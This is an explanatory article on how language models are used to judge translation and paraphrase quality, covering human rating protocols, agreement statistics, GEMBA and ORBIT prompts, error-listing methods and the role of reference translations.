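# Language models as judges of translation and paraphrase quality: prompts, aspect order and reliability

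## How translations and paraphrases are rated, and what agreement means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. To have one grade a translation, a developer gives it the original and the translation, describes a good translation, and asks for a score. A language model used this way is called a *judge*. Developers use judges mostly to save money, because professional translators work slowly and a team comparing versions of a translation system may want thousands of ratings. But a judge's scores are useful only if they match those of competent human raters. Those raters follow set procedures, and two sets of scores can match in more than one way.

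If a translation system turns the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* into "The dog stayed inside," the German sentence is the *source* and the English one is the *candidate*, the text being judged. A human translator's version, "The dog ran outside," can serve as a *reference* to compare the candidate with. A judge given only the source and the candidate is *reference-free*. Paraphrase has the same parts, except that the source and candidate are in the same language. For example, "The dog dashed out" is a candidate paraphrase of "The dog ran outside."

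*Accuracy*, which many papers call adequacy, is how much of the source's meaning the candidate keeps. *Fluency* is how well the candidate reads in its own language. If the source means "The dog is running outside," then "The dog stayed inside" is fluent but inaccurate. "The dog is outside run" conveys the meaning, but in ungrammatical English.

Even good translators cannot always be both accurate and fluent. The German idiom *da liegt der Hund begraben* means "that's the crux of the matter," but its literal translation is "that's where the dog lies buried." The literal version keeps the wording but sounds odd in English, while the natural version loses the image. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) defines both qualities as probabilities. For a source x and a translation y, accuracy is p(x|y), the probability of the source given the translation, and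 fluency is p(y), the probability of the translation by itself. The literal version scores high on p(x|y) and low on p(y). Across a whole corpus, accuracy and fluency are positively correlated, because easy sentences are translated well on both counts and hard ones badly, but among translations of the same sentence they are negatively correlated. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) shows that the tradeoff holds for every accuracy metric it considers. Any single quality score therefore weights accuracy against fluency, even if nobody chose the weights.

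### Three ways for people to score a translation

Most of the human ratings that researchers use to test judges come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organizers have several times changed how they collect them. In 2006 and 2007, raters gave separate scores for adequacy and fluency. For the next decade, they ranked translations against each other. In 2017 WMT moved to *direct assessment*, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. Direct assessment is quick and needs no special training, but it is noisy, so organizers have to average many ratings to get a stable result. Since 2022 they have added short descriptions along the scale, which made raters agree more.

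*Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM, replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. The rater, ideally a professional translator with MQM training, highlights each error, gives it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and a severity. The rater never picks a score. A formula computes one from the marks, and the usual weights come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*:

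| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Whole segment too garbled to analyze | 25 |

A segment with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced space before a comma scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. Lower is better, though many papers make the score negative so that higher is better. A punctuation error usually adds only 0.1 because software can fix it easily and it rarely changes the meaning. One that does change the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", is major and adds 5.

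The weight of 5 for major errors is a practical choice. Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and kept the value that best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the power to tell them apart. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) later provided support for this choice. Its raters marked errors and also gave a free score, and the major weight that best reproduced the free scores was 4.8, though this was for English–German only.

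The rating protocol can change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues re-rated the English–German translations from WMT 2020 with MQM. One of the three human translations had finished last of ten in the original ranking, behind every machine translation system. Under MQM it came third, behind the other two human translations. A judge that agreed perfectly with the original ratings would have made the same mistake.

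MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. Its penalty also grows with the length of the text. A text with two major errors gets a penalty of 10, and two copies of that text together get 20, though the quality is the same. Freitag and colleagues limited this effect by having raters mark at most five errors per segment.

*Error Span Annotation*, or ESA, is the compromise that Kocmi and colleagues proposed. The rater highlights errors as minor or major, skips the categories, and then sets a slider between 0 and 100 with the highlights still in view. The slider has four labels: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100. The dog sentences above come from the tutorial for these raters. "The dog walked outside" has one minor error and should get about 80. "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should get about 20.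 A version that leaves out the dog altogether should get 5. (Raters mark omissions on a special "missing" tag, since there is nothing in the translation to highlight.)

In the English–German trial, rating a paragraph took 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM, and ESA ranked the systems about as well. The score that raters set on the slider also did better than one computed from the errors they highlighted, so their final judgment adds information that the error list leaves out.

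ESA has since become the default. WMT's 2025 competition used it for all the human-rated language pairs except two, which kept MQM (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The newest variant shows raters several translations of the same document side by side, and they still score each one separately from 0 to 100 (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive ESA*). With three translations on the screen, professional English–Japanese translators took 53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8, and they agreed with each other more. Translations shown beside a strong one received lower scores, by a very small but consistent amount. WMT (2026) adopted this version as its standard for testing automatic scoring.

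### Metrics and prompted judges

Automatic scoring is much older than language-model judges. BLEU, the best-known word-overlap metric, measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short. Word overlap can favor a wrong candidate over a correct one. If the reference is "The dog ran outside," the wrong candidate "The dog stayed inside" shares two of its four words with the reference, while the correct candidate "The hound dashed out" shares only one.

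Trained metrics avoid this problem by learning from human ratings. COMET turns the source, candidate and reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and predicts a score from them. It was trained on direct assessments from earlier WMT competitions. MetricX works similarly but uses a bigger model, trained on both direct assessments and MQM scores.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that most popular metrics favor adequacy (accuracy of meaning) over fluency, and that WMT's procedure for testing metrics does too, because of the translations included in its test sets. Developers can also train translation systems to score well on a metric. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT topped WMT's automatic rankings in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters.

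Unlike both kinds of metric, a prompted judge follows written instructions and needs no training on ratings. Kocmi and Federmann showed in 2023, with a set of prompts named GEMBA, that this could work for translation. For the 2025 tests of automatic scoring, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, gave twelve off-the-shelf language models the same prompt, modeled on ESA, with no training or worked examples. Anyone can edit the prompt to add aspects, change the scale or request a different form of answer. But a trained metric scores in one fixed way, while a prompted judge's scoring can shift slightly with every rewording, so each version of the prompt needs its own check against human raters.

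A judge can score one candidate at a time (*pointwise* judging) or compare two candidates and pick the better one (*pairwise* judging). In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey covering many kinds of text, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that either method can replace the other. A judge may score one text 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it sees them together. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

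Scores also come at two levels. A *segment* is a passage that gets its own score. In WMT's data, it was usually a sentence until 2024. In 2025, English segments averaged around 95 words in the news texts and more in the other types of text. A *system-level* score is the average over all the segments that one translation system produced. Averaging cancels random error, so a judge that is erratic on single passages can still rank whole systems well, but it does not remove a bias that affects every passage from the same system.

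### Measuring agreement

Later sections use four statistics.

*Pearson correlation* measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall in a straight line with the human's. With h for the human scores, j for the judge's, and h̄ and j̄ for their averages,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(j − j̄)² )

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1. It uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average, so it doesn't show whether a judge is consistently generous or harsh. A few extreme scores can also inflate it, which is one reason Lavie and colleagues prefer measures based on ranking.

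*Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the simplest of those. It is the share of pairs, either of systems or of candidates for the same source, on which judge and human agree about which is better. Thirteen sets of translations make 78 pairs, so each mistake lowers accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. A plain count gives near ties the same weight as large differences. WMT now uses a softer version at the system level, which also takes into account how statistically certain each difference is. On the 2025 data, the softer version gave nearly the same accuracies but separated the automatic scorers into 20 distinct ranks, compared with 10 under the plain count.

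*F1* measures how well a judge's error highlighting matches a human's. Precision is the share of the judge's highlighting that the human also highlighted, recall is the share of the human's highlighting that the judge also highlighted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). WMT measures the highlighting in characters. If the human marks "stayed inside" (13 characters with the space) and the judge marks only "inside" (6), precision is 1, recall is 6/13, and F1 is 0.63. If the judge also called the error minor where the human called it major, it would get half credit and an F1 of 0.32.

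*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement on the scores themselves, with an allowance for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same segment. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores from the whole pool, whichever segments they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, which is a demanding threshold for translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses alpha rather than Pearson because alpha compares absolute scores. It reports that agreement among human raters was well below 0.667 on MQM ratings from WMT 2023.

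These numbers can differ widely, as in this example. Five systems translate the same passage, and a human scores the five segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Judge A scores every segment two points higher than the human does. Judge B matches the human on every segment except segment 3.

| Segment | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
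| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Judge A's scores correlate perfectly with the human's and rank the systems in the same order, but their absolute agreement is poor. Every squared difference is 4 and the expected disagreement is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.40. Judge A rates a translation as perfect when the human thinks it keeps only most of the meaning. Judge B has a much higher alpha but is a worse guide to which system is best, because it scores system 3 above system 4 and level with system 5.

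Alpha also depends on how widely the scores spread. If a human gave scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale of 100, and a judge scored each candidate two points higher, alpha would be 0.998. But when all the candidates are about equally good, even small disagreements can make alpha low.

So the right statistic depends on how the judge will be used. A team choosing between translation systems needs pairwise accuracy at the system level, and Judge A is good enough for that. A program that generates several candidates for each source and keeps the best one needs pairwise accuracy among candidates for the same source, which a good system-level result does not guarantee.

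A publisher who wants to release every translation that scores 4 or more, and send the rest to an editor, needs absolute agreement. The human in the table would release one segment and Judge A would release three. The relevant figures are alpha and the average gap in points. The perfect correlation is still useful to the publisher, because a steady offset is easy to correct. A small set of human ratings would reveal the two-point difference, and subtracting it would make Judge A's scores match the human's. If the editor wants the judge to mark what needs fixing, the publisher needs F1 on the error spans, because none of the score statistics measure that.

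## Asking for one score or for a list of errors

A developer can ask a judge for a score directly, or ask it to list the errors in a translation and have a program compute a score from the list, as with MQM. The two kinds of prompt share most of their parts.

### The parts of a scoring prompt

This short prompt asks for scores directly, using the dog sentence from the previous section:

```
Rate the quality of this translation from German to English.

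German source: Der Hund ist rausgerannt.
English reference translation: The dog ran outside.
English translation to rate: The dog stayed inside.

Score the translation on each of these aspects, in this order:
1. Accuracy: how much of the source's meaning it keeps
2. Fluency: how well it reads as English
3. Terminology: whether it uses the right terms for the subject
4. Style: whether its tone and formality match the source

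Use whole numbers from 1 to 5:
1 = very poor, 2 = poor, 3 = acceptable, 4 = good, 5 = excellent

Answer with four numbers separated by commas and nothing else.
```

The first line states the task and the languages. The next three give the source, the reference and the candidate. Developers usually keep the rest of the wording fixed as a *template*, and a program inserts new texts for each segment. Deleting the reference line makes the judge reference-free.

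The numbered list defines the aspects and sets the *aspect order*, the order in which the judge reads and scores them. The scale describes each possible score, and its *option order* runs from worst to best. The last line sets a *numeric-only* answer format, so a program can read the scores without extracting them from an explanation.

A reasonable answer here is "1, 5, 5, 5", since the candidate is good English but has the wrong meaning. If the developer averages these scores, the translation gets a 4, which is "good" on the scale. So the result also depends on how the developer combines the scores, which is not part of the prompt. Later sections change this prompt one part at a time.

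### GEMBA: one score per translation

Prompts of this kind began with GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment). In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) wrote four templates, each with and without a reference, and tested them on nine versions of OpenAI's GPT models. They compared the results with professional MQM ratings from WMT 2022 for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. The table gives system-level pairwise accuracy for GPT-4, the strongest of the nine.

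| Template | What the judge gives | With reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | A score from 0 to 100, with only the two ends described | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| Scalar quality | A score from 0 to 100, with four descriptions along the scale | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Stars | One to five stars, each described | 91.2% | 89.1% |
| Classes | One of five labels, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation" | 89.1% | 91.2% |

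MetricX XXL, the best trained metric in that year's competition, reached 85.0%, and BLEU reached 70.8%. The GPT models' result was surprising in early 2023 because they had no special training for the task. GPT-3.5 and later versions did well, but two of the smaller GPT-3 models did little better than random guessing. Ada, the smallest, answered one request for a score with a numbered list in which most lines read "It exists in my text."

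Kocmi and Federmann describe direct assessment as the best of the four templates, but in their full results the stars and classes templates each scored higher with GPT-4. The top template also changed when they removed the reference, so the results don't show that any one template is best. A template that works well with one model can work poorly with another. Without a reference, the classes template scored 91.2% with GPT-4 and only 62.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

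GEMBA did less well on single segments, where GPT-4 was slightly behind the best trained metrics. One likely reason is that it gave so many identical scores, which can't show which of two translations is better. With the reference-free direct-assessment prompt, 60.6% of its scores were exactly 95. Averages over a whole test set still separated the systems because better systems got high scores more often.

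Even a single score takes some work to extract from a model's answer. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo often added an explanation, so the program kept only the first number. Two-star ratings came back as "2", "two", "2 stars" or two asterisks, and were sometimes written in the language of the translation. If an answer had no usable score, the program asked again with a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

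### GEMBA-MQM: a list of errors

Kocmi and Federmann then replaced the score with a list of errors in *GEMBA-MQM* (2023). Their prompt gives the judge a source and a candidate, with no reference, and asks for each error's category and severity. Critical errors prevent the reader from understanding the text, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable, and minor errors do neither. These definitions are a little odd for translation. Read literally, they make "The dog stayed inside" a minor error even if it means the opposite of the source, because the sentence is easy to read and understand.

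The prompt also includes three worked examples, which stay the same for every language pair. In one of them, a customer service agent writes in English that they can't discuss an order without the account holder's permission. The German translation ends with the words "dies mit dir involvement", leaving an English noun where the verb should be. The example lists four errors. The judge never gives a score. A program applies the usual MQM weights and charges 25 points for a critical error:

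| Error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "involvement" (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
| "the account holder" missing from the first sentence | Major | 5 |
| "wäre" (grammar) | Minor | 1 |
| "dir", an informal "you", addressed to a customer | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | 12 |

If a judge labeled the informal "dir" a major error, the total would be 16. If it labeled the missing account holder critical, the total would be 32. The severity labels can therefore affect the total much more than the number of errors does.

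The same judge can rate the severity of errors differently from run to run. In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini judge every segment ten times. One segment was the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", in which "center" is a verb. The German translation referred to a "water center" and left out the exhibition. Every run listed two or three errors, but the severity penalties totaled 6 in five runs, 11 in three, and 50 and 55 in the other two. The two runs with the highest totals each labeled two errors critical.

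His remedy is to combine the ten runs. The program discards extreme outliers, sorts the remaining totals from best to worst, and averages them with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The headline gets 8.5, where a plain average would give about 17. The weighting favors low totals because these judges often report errors that aren't there. On WMT 2024 data the combined score ranked first among all the metrics compared, with an average agreement of 0.728. Single runs scored between 0.716 and 0.723, so the noise in any one run lowered agreement only slightly over a whole test set.

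The list of categories also affects which errors a judge reports. An early version of GEMBA-MQM included a "locale convention" category for problems such as date and currency formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it reported in this category, and flagged the word "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of those errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0% on Microsoft's internal Czech and German data, barely changed across fifteen languages, and fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on the WMT 2022 data.

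On WMT 2022, asking GPT-4 for a list of errors ranked translation systems about as well as asking it for a single score. GEMBA-MQM, which asks for errors, reached 89.4%, compared with 87.6% to 91.2% for the four reference-free GEMBA templates, which ask for a score. On WMT 2023, GEMBA-MQM came first at the system level with 96.5%, just ahead of a trained metric at 95.2%, but that table didn't include the single-score templates. A stronger reason to ask for errors is that a person can check the list and an editor can use it.

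Both kinds of prompt can give different results when the model's owner changes the model. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 and much worse ones in May 2025, from what appeared to be the same model. He recovered the old results only by requesting a specific older version.

### Who should add up the errors

Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) show in *MITRA-Swarm* why it is a bad idea to have the judge both list the errors and compute the total. They built a system for translating classical Sanskrit into English and tested twelve versions of it on 1,000 verses, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge had to list every error with its category, severity, exact words and a short explanation. It then had to compute the total by starting at 100, subtracting 25, 5 or 1 for each error, and stopping at 0.

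A program applied the same formula to the errors the judge had listed, and its total differed from the judge's on 96.4% of items. The average gap was 16.37 points, equivalent to more than three major errors, although the judge listed only about three errors of any kind per verse. The judge's total was more likely a general impression presented as a sum than a slip in adding a few 5s and 1s. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, on a smaller sample, reduced the disagreement to 79.3% of items and the average gap to 8.46 points.

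GPT-4o mini is a small model, and stronger ones may well follow the formula. But a program can easily do the sum and get it right every time, so there is no reason to rely on a model for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported only the recomputed totals.

Doing the sum outside the model also lets researchers change the weights later without rerunning the judge. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found this useful because their judges were stricter than the human annotators. On Chinese–English, GPT-4o listed 3.29 errors per segment, while the human annotators marked 1.59. Many of the extra errors were real but subtle. For example, GPT-4o marked "The battery is working" as an error where the source sentence means the battery is in use.

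Wang and colleagues therefore asked for severity on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of "major" or "minor". They first counted 4 and 5 as major and everything else as minor. Discarding severities 1 and 2, so that only 3 counted as minor, cut the number of errors almost in half, from 2,428 to 1,307, and raised the Pearson correlation with human scores slightly, from 0.492 to 0.504. This required changing only a few lines of code.

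The judge's overall impression may still be useful. Human ESA raters' own scores were better than the ones computed from their marks, and the same could be true of models. The MITRA-Swarm study had no human ratings to compare the two totals with, so it can't show which one measured quality better. A developer who wants the judge's impression should ask for it directly instead of asking the judge to calculate a score with a formula.

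GEMBA-ESA works this way, with the judge following the same steps as a human ESA rater. In Junczys-Dowmunt's WMT 2024 comparison, its average agreement was 0.711, slightly below the single runs of his error-counting prompt. The two methods used different models, so the gap is only weak evidence of which is better.

A model can also score translations well but list their errors poorly. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on three language pairs from WMT 2025, using a single prompt that asked for errors, corrections, a corrected translation and a score from 0 to 100. At the system level, the scores from one of the models, Qwen3, reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83, close to GEMBA-MQM V2's 0.84. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.71.

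Qwen3's error lists were much worse. A simple filter removed half of the 44,099 errors it listed for Czech–German, because the quoted words weren't in the translation or the same error appeared twice. Even after filtering, F1 was only 10%, compared with 30% to 37% between human annotators on these language pairs.

### What makes a judge better at finding errors

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of error-listing prompts. Most of the team works at Yandex, the Russian technology company. They took 300 English passages of fiction, news, speech and social media from WMT 2024 and 2025, along with two Russian translations of each, and chose difficult cases.

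Three professional translators independently marked errors in each segment using a protocol named RATE, which has five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The researchers used two translators' marks as the standard and compared the third's with each, which gave an average F1 of 45.5%, the human baseline for a model judge to match. The figure is low because the translations were mostly good, their errors were subtle, and even professionals often mark different errors.

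These experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, compared with about 68 seconds for WMT's own ESA raters on English–Russian, and marked more than five errors in a typical segment. Popov and colleagues found that the original WMT raters had caught only 12.3% of the errors the experts marked. This helps to explain an apparent conflict between studies, since models that report too many errors by the standard of WMT's raters may report too few by the standard of experts with more time.

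The F1 here is more lenient than WMT's, which counts characters. It treats the judge's mark and the expert's mark as a full match if they share at least one character. If an expert marks "inside" in "The dog stayed inside" and the judge marks the whole sentence, the judge gets full credit.

#### Instructions and examples

The first experiment compared eight sets of instructions, all with GPT-5.2. The two GEMBA prompts kept their original worked examples, and the others had none. The last column shows how often the better of two translations got the smaller MQM penalty, based on the errors the judge listed.

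| Instructions | F1 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 27.0% | 60.7% |
| GEMBA-ESA | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| UMB-v5, a detailed MQM prompt by another team | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| RATE, full definitions | 31.2% | 58.3% |
| Human MQM guidelines, adapted | 31.4% | 63.0% |
| RATE, brief version | 34.2% | 59.7% |
| Human ESA guidelines, adapted | 35.5% | 59.3% |
| RATE, full definitions with short illustrations | 39.3% | 56.7% |

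The GEMBA prompts did worst, mainly because they missed so many errors. GEMBA-MQM found only 19.9% of the errors experts had marked. Longer instructions didn't reliably help. The full RATE definitions did worse than the brief version until the researchers added a short example to each category.

The instructions with the highest F1 for finding errors were second from last at picking the better translation. There were only 300 pairs, so many of the gaps in the last column could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the two abilities improve together.

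Next, the researchers added worked examples to the best instructions. Examples taken from ordinary WMT annotations lowered F1 from 39.3% to 37.0%. Examples annotated by one expert made little difference, with an F1 of 38.8%. The only examples that consistently helped came from a small set that several experts had annotated and then discussed until they agreed. The quality of the examples mattered much more than their number. Using eight examples instead of one barely changed the average result, although results were less stable with one example than with two or more.

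The choice of examples also mattered. Two examples that together covered most of the error categories and severities raised F1 to 44.8%, and using three or four gave no further gain. With those two examples, the brief instructions slightly overtook the long ones, at 45.7%. GEMBA-MQM with the same two examples rose only to 34.7%, so good examples couldn't fully make up for weaker instructions. Popov and colleagues named the best-scoring combination ORBIT-SC, where SC stands for "single call", because it sends the model one request per translation.

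They repeated the main comparisons on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which shows which findings are reliable. The carefully chosen examples improved both models' results by about ten points. The short illustrations, which had added eight points for GPT-5.2, added 1.5 for Claude and none for Gemini. A developer with limited time should prepare two good worked examples before refining the definitions.

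#### Different models, and several at once

With the prompt fixed, the researchers compared twelve models. This table shows five of them, along with the third expert and a combination of three models:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third human expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 51.2% | 47.9% | 74.7% |
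| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 65.7% |
| Grok-4 | 50.4% | 35.8% | 41.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8% | 17.4% | 24.6% | 53.0% |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 69.3% |

The top three models are close on F1, but GPT-5.4 finds more errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro raises fewer false alarms. Gemini also picks the better translation much more often, nearly matching the expert. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per segment, more than twice as many as the experts, and most matched nothing the experts had marked.

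Both people and models had trouble rating severity. The third expert marked 65.3% of the errors that the others called major, but gave only 54.0% a severity of at least 3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 marked 74.7% and gave 61.3% a severity that high. A judge can therefore find the right errors but still produce the wrong total because it misjudges their severity.

Popov and colleagues also tried several requests per translation. Asking GPT-5.4 to review its own list and add missed errors raised recall but lowered precision, and F1 fell from 48.7% to 47.8%. When the second pass could also edit the first list, F1 reached 49.1%, too small a gain to justify a second request. Using one pass for errors of meaning and another for all other errors lowered F1.

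Combining different models worked best. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced a list of errors, and Claude merged the three into one. This method, ORBIT-MC (for "multi-call"), reached an F1 of 52.1%. When GPT-5.4 merged the lists instead, F1 was 48.0%, lower than GPT-5.4 scored alone. Some of ORBIT-MC's gain came from repetition, because merging three runs of a single model reached 50.8%. Adding Grok-4 and another model that tended to mark too much lowered the combination's F1 to 50.3%.

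The combined judge's 52.1% against 45.5% means that it agrees with two experts more closely than a third expert does, under a rule that ignores where a mark begins and ends. This does not necessarily make it better than a professional. Popov and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that gives partial credit for partial overlap. If the expert marks "inside" and the judge marks all 21 characters of "The dog stayed inside", the judge's precision for that mark drops from 1 under the first rule to 6/21, or 0.29, under the stricter one.

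Under this rule, F1 falls to about 40% for the third expert, 39.6% for Gemini and 36.8% for Claude. The models' scores fall further because they tend to mark longer stretches of text, so the single-model judges' lead over the expert depends on the matching rule. The combined judge is also still worse than the expert at picking the better translation. It is fair to say that the models are about as good as an expert at locating errors, but not that they are better.

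Some of the judge's apparent false alarms may be real errors that the experts missed. In a separate trial, experts marked 5.60 errors per segment on their own and 7.04 after seeing the combined judge's report. But people can also be persuaded to mark errors that aren't there, and the trial had no way to check whether the errors they added were real.

The judges are far cheaper than people. For 10,000 segments, one pass by a professional would cost about $48,920, and one by a bilingual rater without translation training about $6,500. The three-model combination costs about $1,720, and a single request per segment costs $85 with GPT-5.4 or $20 with Gemini 3 Flash. The single request is better value for most purposes, since the combination costs about twenty times as much as GPT-5.4 alone and adds 3.4 points of F1.

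#### Other languages

Finally, the researchers tested the same prompts on five other language pairs, using existing human marks from WMT. The figures are F1 scores. "Second human" is another annotator compared with the same standard. The ESA guidelines are the adapted ones from the first experiment, without worked examples.

| Language pair | Human marks | Second human | ESA guidelines | ORBIT, single call | ORBIT, three models |
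|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MQM | 35.7% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 42.9% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Czech–German | ESA | 27.2% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| English–Italian | ESA | 22.6% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 16.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

On the two MQM pairs, ORBIT beat both the second annotator and the ESA guidelines. The worked examples were still the English–Russian ones, and replacing them with examples in each pair's own languages didn't help. This is useful when there is no budget for new expert examples in each language.

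On the three ESA pairs, the plain ESA guidelines did better than either version of ORBIT. For English–Italian and English–Chinese, the three-model combination did slightly worse than the second human, with a precision of around 10%. ESA raters mark far fewer errors than the experts whose work shaped ORBIT, so most of ORBIT's extra marks count as mistakes, though some may be real errors that the ESA raters did not mark. A team that wants to reproduce the marks of quick raters should give the judge the instructions those raters had, and use the expert examples only when it wants an expert's level of detail.

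## Putting a reference translation in the prompt

The prompt in the previous section included a human translation, "The dog ran outside," for the judge to compare with the candidate. Reference translations are expensive because a person has to translate every source text. Whether they are worth the money depends mainly on how well the judge reads the source language and how good the references are.

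### Three things called a reference

"Reference" usually means a human translation shown to the judge for comparison. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a paper on training translation models, adds one to a judge prompt modeled on ESA to make the scores more accurate.

A human reference translation can provide information that the judge model may lack. The Chinese saying 说曹操，曹操到 literally means "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives," and a good English translation is "speak of the devil." A judge that hasn't learned the saying might mark this as a mistranslation because there is no devil in the source. A reference that also uses "speak of the devil" would prevent that mistake. But the judge might also treat the reference's wording as the only correct one, or accept the translator's errors as correct.

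"Reference" can also mean a *labelled answer*, an example that the prompt marks with the top score, such as "This translation scores 5: The dog ran outside." It shows the judge what the source means and what a top-scoring translation looks like. It probably also makes the judge favor that wording more than an unlabelled reference would, because the prompt explicitly gives that wording a 5. The section on numeric-only answers covers a test of labelled answers.

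A *generated reference* is a translation that the model writes before scoring. It takes little effort to produce, but it adds no outside knowledge, so it can help only if the model translates better than it judges. If the model misreads the source, its reference will repeat the error and make a correct candidate look wrong.

### Three hard cases

A correct candidate can differ greatly from the reference in wording or interpretation. Different wording is a serious problem for BLEU, but a language model can usually tell that "The hound dashed out" means the same as "The dog ran outside." Different interpretations are harder for it to judge. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The sentence doesn't show whose proposal it was. Suppose the reference says it was Mohan's and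 the candidate says it was Ravi's. The source allows both readings, but a judge that relies on the reference will treat the candidate's as a major error.

The reference can also be wrong. If the reference is "The dog stayed inside," the correct candidate "The dog ran outside" looks like a mistranslation, and the incorrect "The dog remained indoors" looks perfect. The judge can avoid both mistakes only by checking the German source.

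Finally, the candidate can be better than the reference. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) had models translate "I am glad that you agree," a sarcastic message between two friends, into French. One model, when it wasn't told the setting, wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which addresses the friend with the formal *vous*. When an instruction described the setting, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, which sounds like a real message. If the reference resembled the stiff version, a judge that treated the reference as the standard for a perfect translation would mark the better one down.

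### Whether references improve agreement with people

In the first tests, which Kocmi and Federmann ran on GEMBA with GPT-4 in 2023, adding a reference raised accuracy for two of the four templates and lowered it for the other two.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, examined which texts a judge uses. They took one of the GEMBA templates and showed each judge the candidate alone, with the source, with the reference, or with both. The table gives system-level pairwise accuracy on WMT 2022 data for three language pairs.

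| Judge | Candidate alone | With source | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.7% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.5% | 59.1% | 70.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | 64.6% | 79.6% | 77.0% |

All five judges did best with the reference and no source. The three smallest did worse with the source and candidate than with the candidate alone, even though the candidate alone let them judge little except fluency. Comparing two texts in the same language was easier for these models, and they seem to have been so poor at comparing texts across languages that the source mostly interfered with their judgments.

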